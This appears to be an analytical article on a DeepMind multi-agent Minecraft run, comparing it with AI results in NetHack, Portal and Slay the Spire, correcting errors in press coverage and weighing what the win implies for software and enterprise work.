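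DeepMind did not change the Minecraft harness during the run. Mineflayer helped the agents in some of the same ways as the Pokémon map labels, since it gave them exact information about their surroundings. But nobody added hints when the agents spent seven and a half hours in the End without trying to destroy the crystals.

GPT-6 Astra has since finished Portal, a puzzle game in which players move through a 3D building by linking two openings. tbreak reports that it worked from screenshots and the character's coordinates. According to Notebookcheck, the game was paused while Astra reasoned. The run took almost 24 hours, but only about two were active play. The Argon agents didn't have to interpret images, but Minecraft kept running while they reasoned.

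### Slay the Spire and the value of repeated trials

These single wins don't show how often the models would succeed. Slay the Spire provides better evidence of this, because researchers have run models through it many times. In this card game, a player climbs a tower, fighting monsters and adding cards to a deck. A character that dies has to start again from the bottom.

Ou and Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, tested leading models for the research institute Epoch AI. The best won more than 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

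The gap between the settings is a reason not to read too much into a win on an easy setting, including DeepMind's. But Minecraft's difficulty levels change the game less, and AI Bengineering's single agent had already killed the dragon on Normal, though it had 37 ready-made tools.

*『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると"後半でやたら苦戦する"との研究* (Fujiwara, 2026), an article on the Japanese gaming site AUTOMATON, describes a study which found that AI models playing *Slay the Spire* at its highest difficulty struggle particularly in the second half of the game and die because they play too safely. The Minecraft agents may have made a similar mistake in the End, where they wrote rules for staying alive while the crystals kept healing the dragon.

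Programs built for Slay the Spire do much better at the game than general models. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes one that won 90 of 100 games at the hardest setting with one of the game's characters. It started with almost no knowledge of the rules and learned from about 13.8 million practice games, played in roughly a month on a desktop computer. Its method follows AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. In *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル*, Kaneko (2026) interviewed a co-author of AlphaDefect, a program that wins 80 per cent of its Slay the Spire 2 games at the Ascension 10 level.

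Ten years after AlphaGo, training for one game still produces the stronger player, at least in this case. That training requires building a fast simulator and running millions of games, whereas a general model can start playing the same day and already wins most of the time at the easiest setting.

### "Children do it in an afternoon"

Researchers disagreed about how much the Minecraft win mattered. Tim Rocktäschel, who had worked with Raileanu on a version of NetHack for AI research, welcomed it. Joseph Suarez, who develops software for reinforcement learning, found it far less impressive than winning NetHack, because children finish Minecraft in an afternoon. No organisation defines an official milestone, and Raileanu herself noted that beating the game isn't one.

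Suarez is right that NetHack is less forgiving. Astra's character had to survive all 37,140 turns of its winning game, and one fatal decision near the end would have erased all its progress. DeepMind's agents could carry on after dying, and did so repeatedly. They also played on Easy difficulty and used a library that handled walking and aiming.

His point about children is weaker. The median completion time on HowLongToBeat is 45 hours, much longer than an afternoon, and the beginners in the SIMA Team's test failed most of their attempts at much simpler tasks. A child who finishes the game in an afternoon has probably played it for months and watched other people do it. Argon also started with a lot of knowledge, so it isn't unfair to compare it with a practised child.

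How easily children do something is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. In the same month that Astra won NetHack, Tom's Hardware reported that it had failed to finish Minecraft in 141 hours of play. This would be very surprising if Minecraft were simply the easier game for a language model.

One likely reason is that NetHack is turn-based, so Astra could think as long as it liked before each move. In Minecraft, a Creeper can attack while a model is still reading. NetHack is also text-based, and language models handle text well. The harnesses may matter just as much, since Astra built its own for NetHack and played alone in Vals AI's Minecraft test. A single failure in Minecraft isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

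Suarez's ranking seems right as a judgment of how well the agents played. Winning NetHack takes a long series of good decisions without a fatal one, and the Minecraft players fell far short of that standard. Their run did test things that Kenny's did not, including whether agents can act in real time and share a task among four characters for more than a day.

### What the news reports left out

Most of the press coverage appeared on 19 and 20 October, and its accuracy varied. Tom's Hardware put the Easy difficulty, the self-written programs and the 605 deaths in its headline. Hawking's Gizmodo article also mentioned Easy mode and explained that the agents controlled their characters through scripts rather than directly. He kept the words "to our knowledge" and the conditions on the claim to be first in the body of the article.

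Miranda reported more than 600 deaths but left out the difficulty level, so a reader might conclude that the agents had beaten a harder game than they did. His headline credits Gemini 4 with achieving the impossible, although AI Bengineering's agent had killed the dragon a month before DeepMind published.

He also wrote, incorrectly, that the agents received no special tools made for Minecraft, and in the next sentence that they controlled their characters through Mineflayer, which is such a tool. He probably left out the word "other", since Faldor and colleagues wrote that the team used Mineflayer without "other" game-specific tools written by humans.

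Miranda also left out "to our knowledge", but described the run as the first time a *group* of AI agents had finished Minecraft with standard tools and no instructions on how to do it. That claim is easier to defend than a plain claim to be first, because AI Bengineering used only one agent.

He wrongly gave $1,620 as the standard price of the 1.35 billion input tokens. That is the price of the whole session, and the players' run cost about $1,040 up to the win.

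Leong (2026) made a more misleading mistake about how the agents played. In *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours*, a report for HotHardware, he wrote that they relied on "multimodal reasoning", which means reasoning about images or sound as well as text, but they received only text from the game. A reader who believed him would think Argon had learned to interpret Minecraft's 3D world by sight, which is much harder and which DeepMind explicitly didn't claim.

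Leong also contrasted the agents' approach with "relying on scripts", but the agents did everything in the game by writing and running scripts. He presumably meant scripts that people had written in advance.

Dent's (2026) Engadget headline, *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, matches DeepMind's account. The summary below it attributes the win to the agents sharing tips, threats and mistakes. They did share these, but nobody knows whether that is why they won, because there was no comparison run.

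### From the game to paid work

DeepMind cared about Minecraft partly because, as Faldor and colleagues write in the abstract, complex software engineering and enterprise tasks "demand the same long-horizon coding and multi-agent coordination". Long-horizon coding means writing programs towards a goal that is hours or days away.

They don't go so far as to claim that the agents can therefore do such work, but many readers will draw that conclusion. It depends on three premises:

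1. Winning Minecraft took long-horizon coding and coordination between agents.
2. Complex software and enterprise work takes the same abilities.
3. Agents that show these abilities in Minecraft will also show them at work.

The first premise is only partly true. The agents did coordinate, but the game didn't require it, since a single agent had already killed the dragon. Their coding was also unlike most software engineering. The run was closer to thousands of small coding tasks than to the large and complicated one Hawking describes. The median program ran for about half a minute, and most had no further use after that. Software engineers usually work on one body of code that has to keep working as other people change it, and the nearest equivalent in the run was the 42 helper functions.

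Faldor and colleagues also write that winning required a coherent plan across "thousands of dependent steps", but they list thirteen. The higher number makes sense only if it counts individual programs, many of which replaced lost equipment or repeated a failed attempt.

The second premise is reasonable for large projects, which often take several people days or weeks. The third is the weakest, because Minecraft differs from most workplaces in at least three ways.

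The team could fight the dragon again as often as it liked. Programmers can also retry freely when they test code on a copy of a system, where a crash does no harm and they can undo a bad change. But an agent that deletes a customer's records, sends money to the wrong account or emails a confidential document can't undo the mistake by trying again. Success after 605 deaths is therefore more encouraging for using agents to write and test software than for using them to run a live business system.

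Success was also easy to recognise, because the dragon either dies or it doesn't. Other work can look right and still be bad. In a 2026 note, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes finding moderate problems in an AI-made program based on Slay the Spire that nobody had noticed when scoring it. The METR researcher's general impression was that AI models' work often looks good at first and worse on closer examination. The Minecraft run can't show whether Argon's work has this weakness, because a clumsy plan that kills the dragon counts the same as a good one.

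Finally, people have documented Minecraft more thoroughly than almost any workplace. Argon had learned the recipes and the route before the first program ran. A company's software and habits are mostly private, so a new employee, human or AI, has to learn them on the job. Epoch AI argues that games can be a reasonable stand-in for that kind of learning, but prefers obscure ones that models are unlikely to have learned in training.

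Epoch AI's test uses a little-known board game, Earthborne Rangers. Each model plays eight games to learn and two for a score, and the better score counts. In its first report on the test, Epoch AI found that models didn't improve with practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, however, it has seen leading models play better than the median person on average, and occasionally as well as the best people. Current models can evidently play unfamiliar games well, which makes DeepMind's third premise more plausible than the Minecraft run alone does.

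The game was harder than office work in one respect, because monsters could attack an agent while it paused to think. Without them, the same agents might have made far fewer serious mistakes.

The run is also only indirect evidence of the agent's ability at software. DeepMind took an agent it already used for software and tried it on Minecraft, so the result shows that software tools and habits can carry over to a game. DeepMind could measure the agent's software ability directly by testing it on software tasks.

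Epoch AI has tested directly whether AI models could replace its own staff. Mantell and Stewart report that its researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks from the institute, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Their verdict in October 2026 was "not yet".
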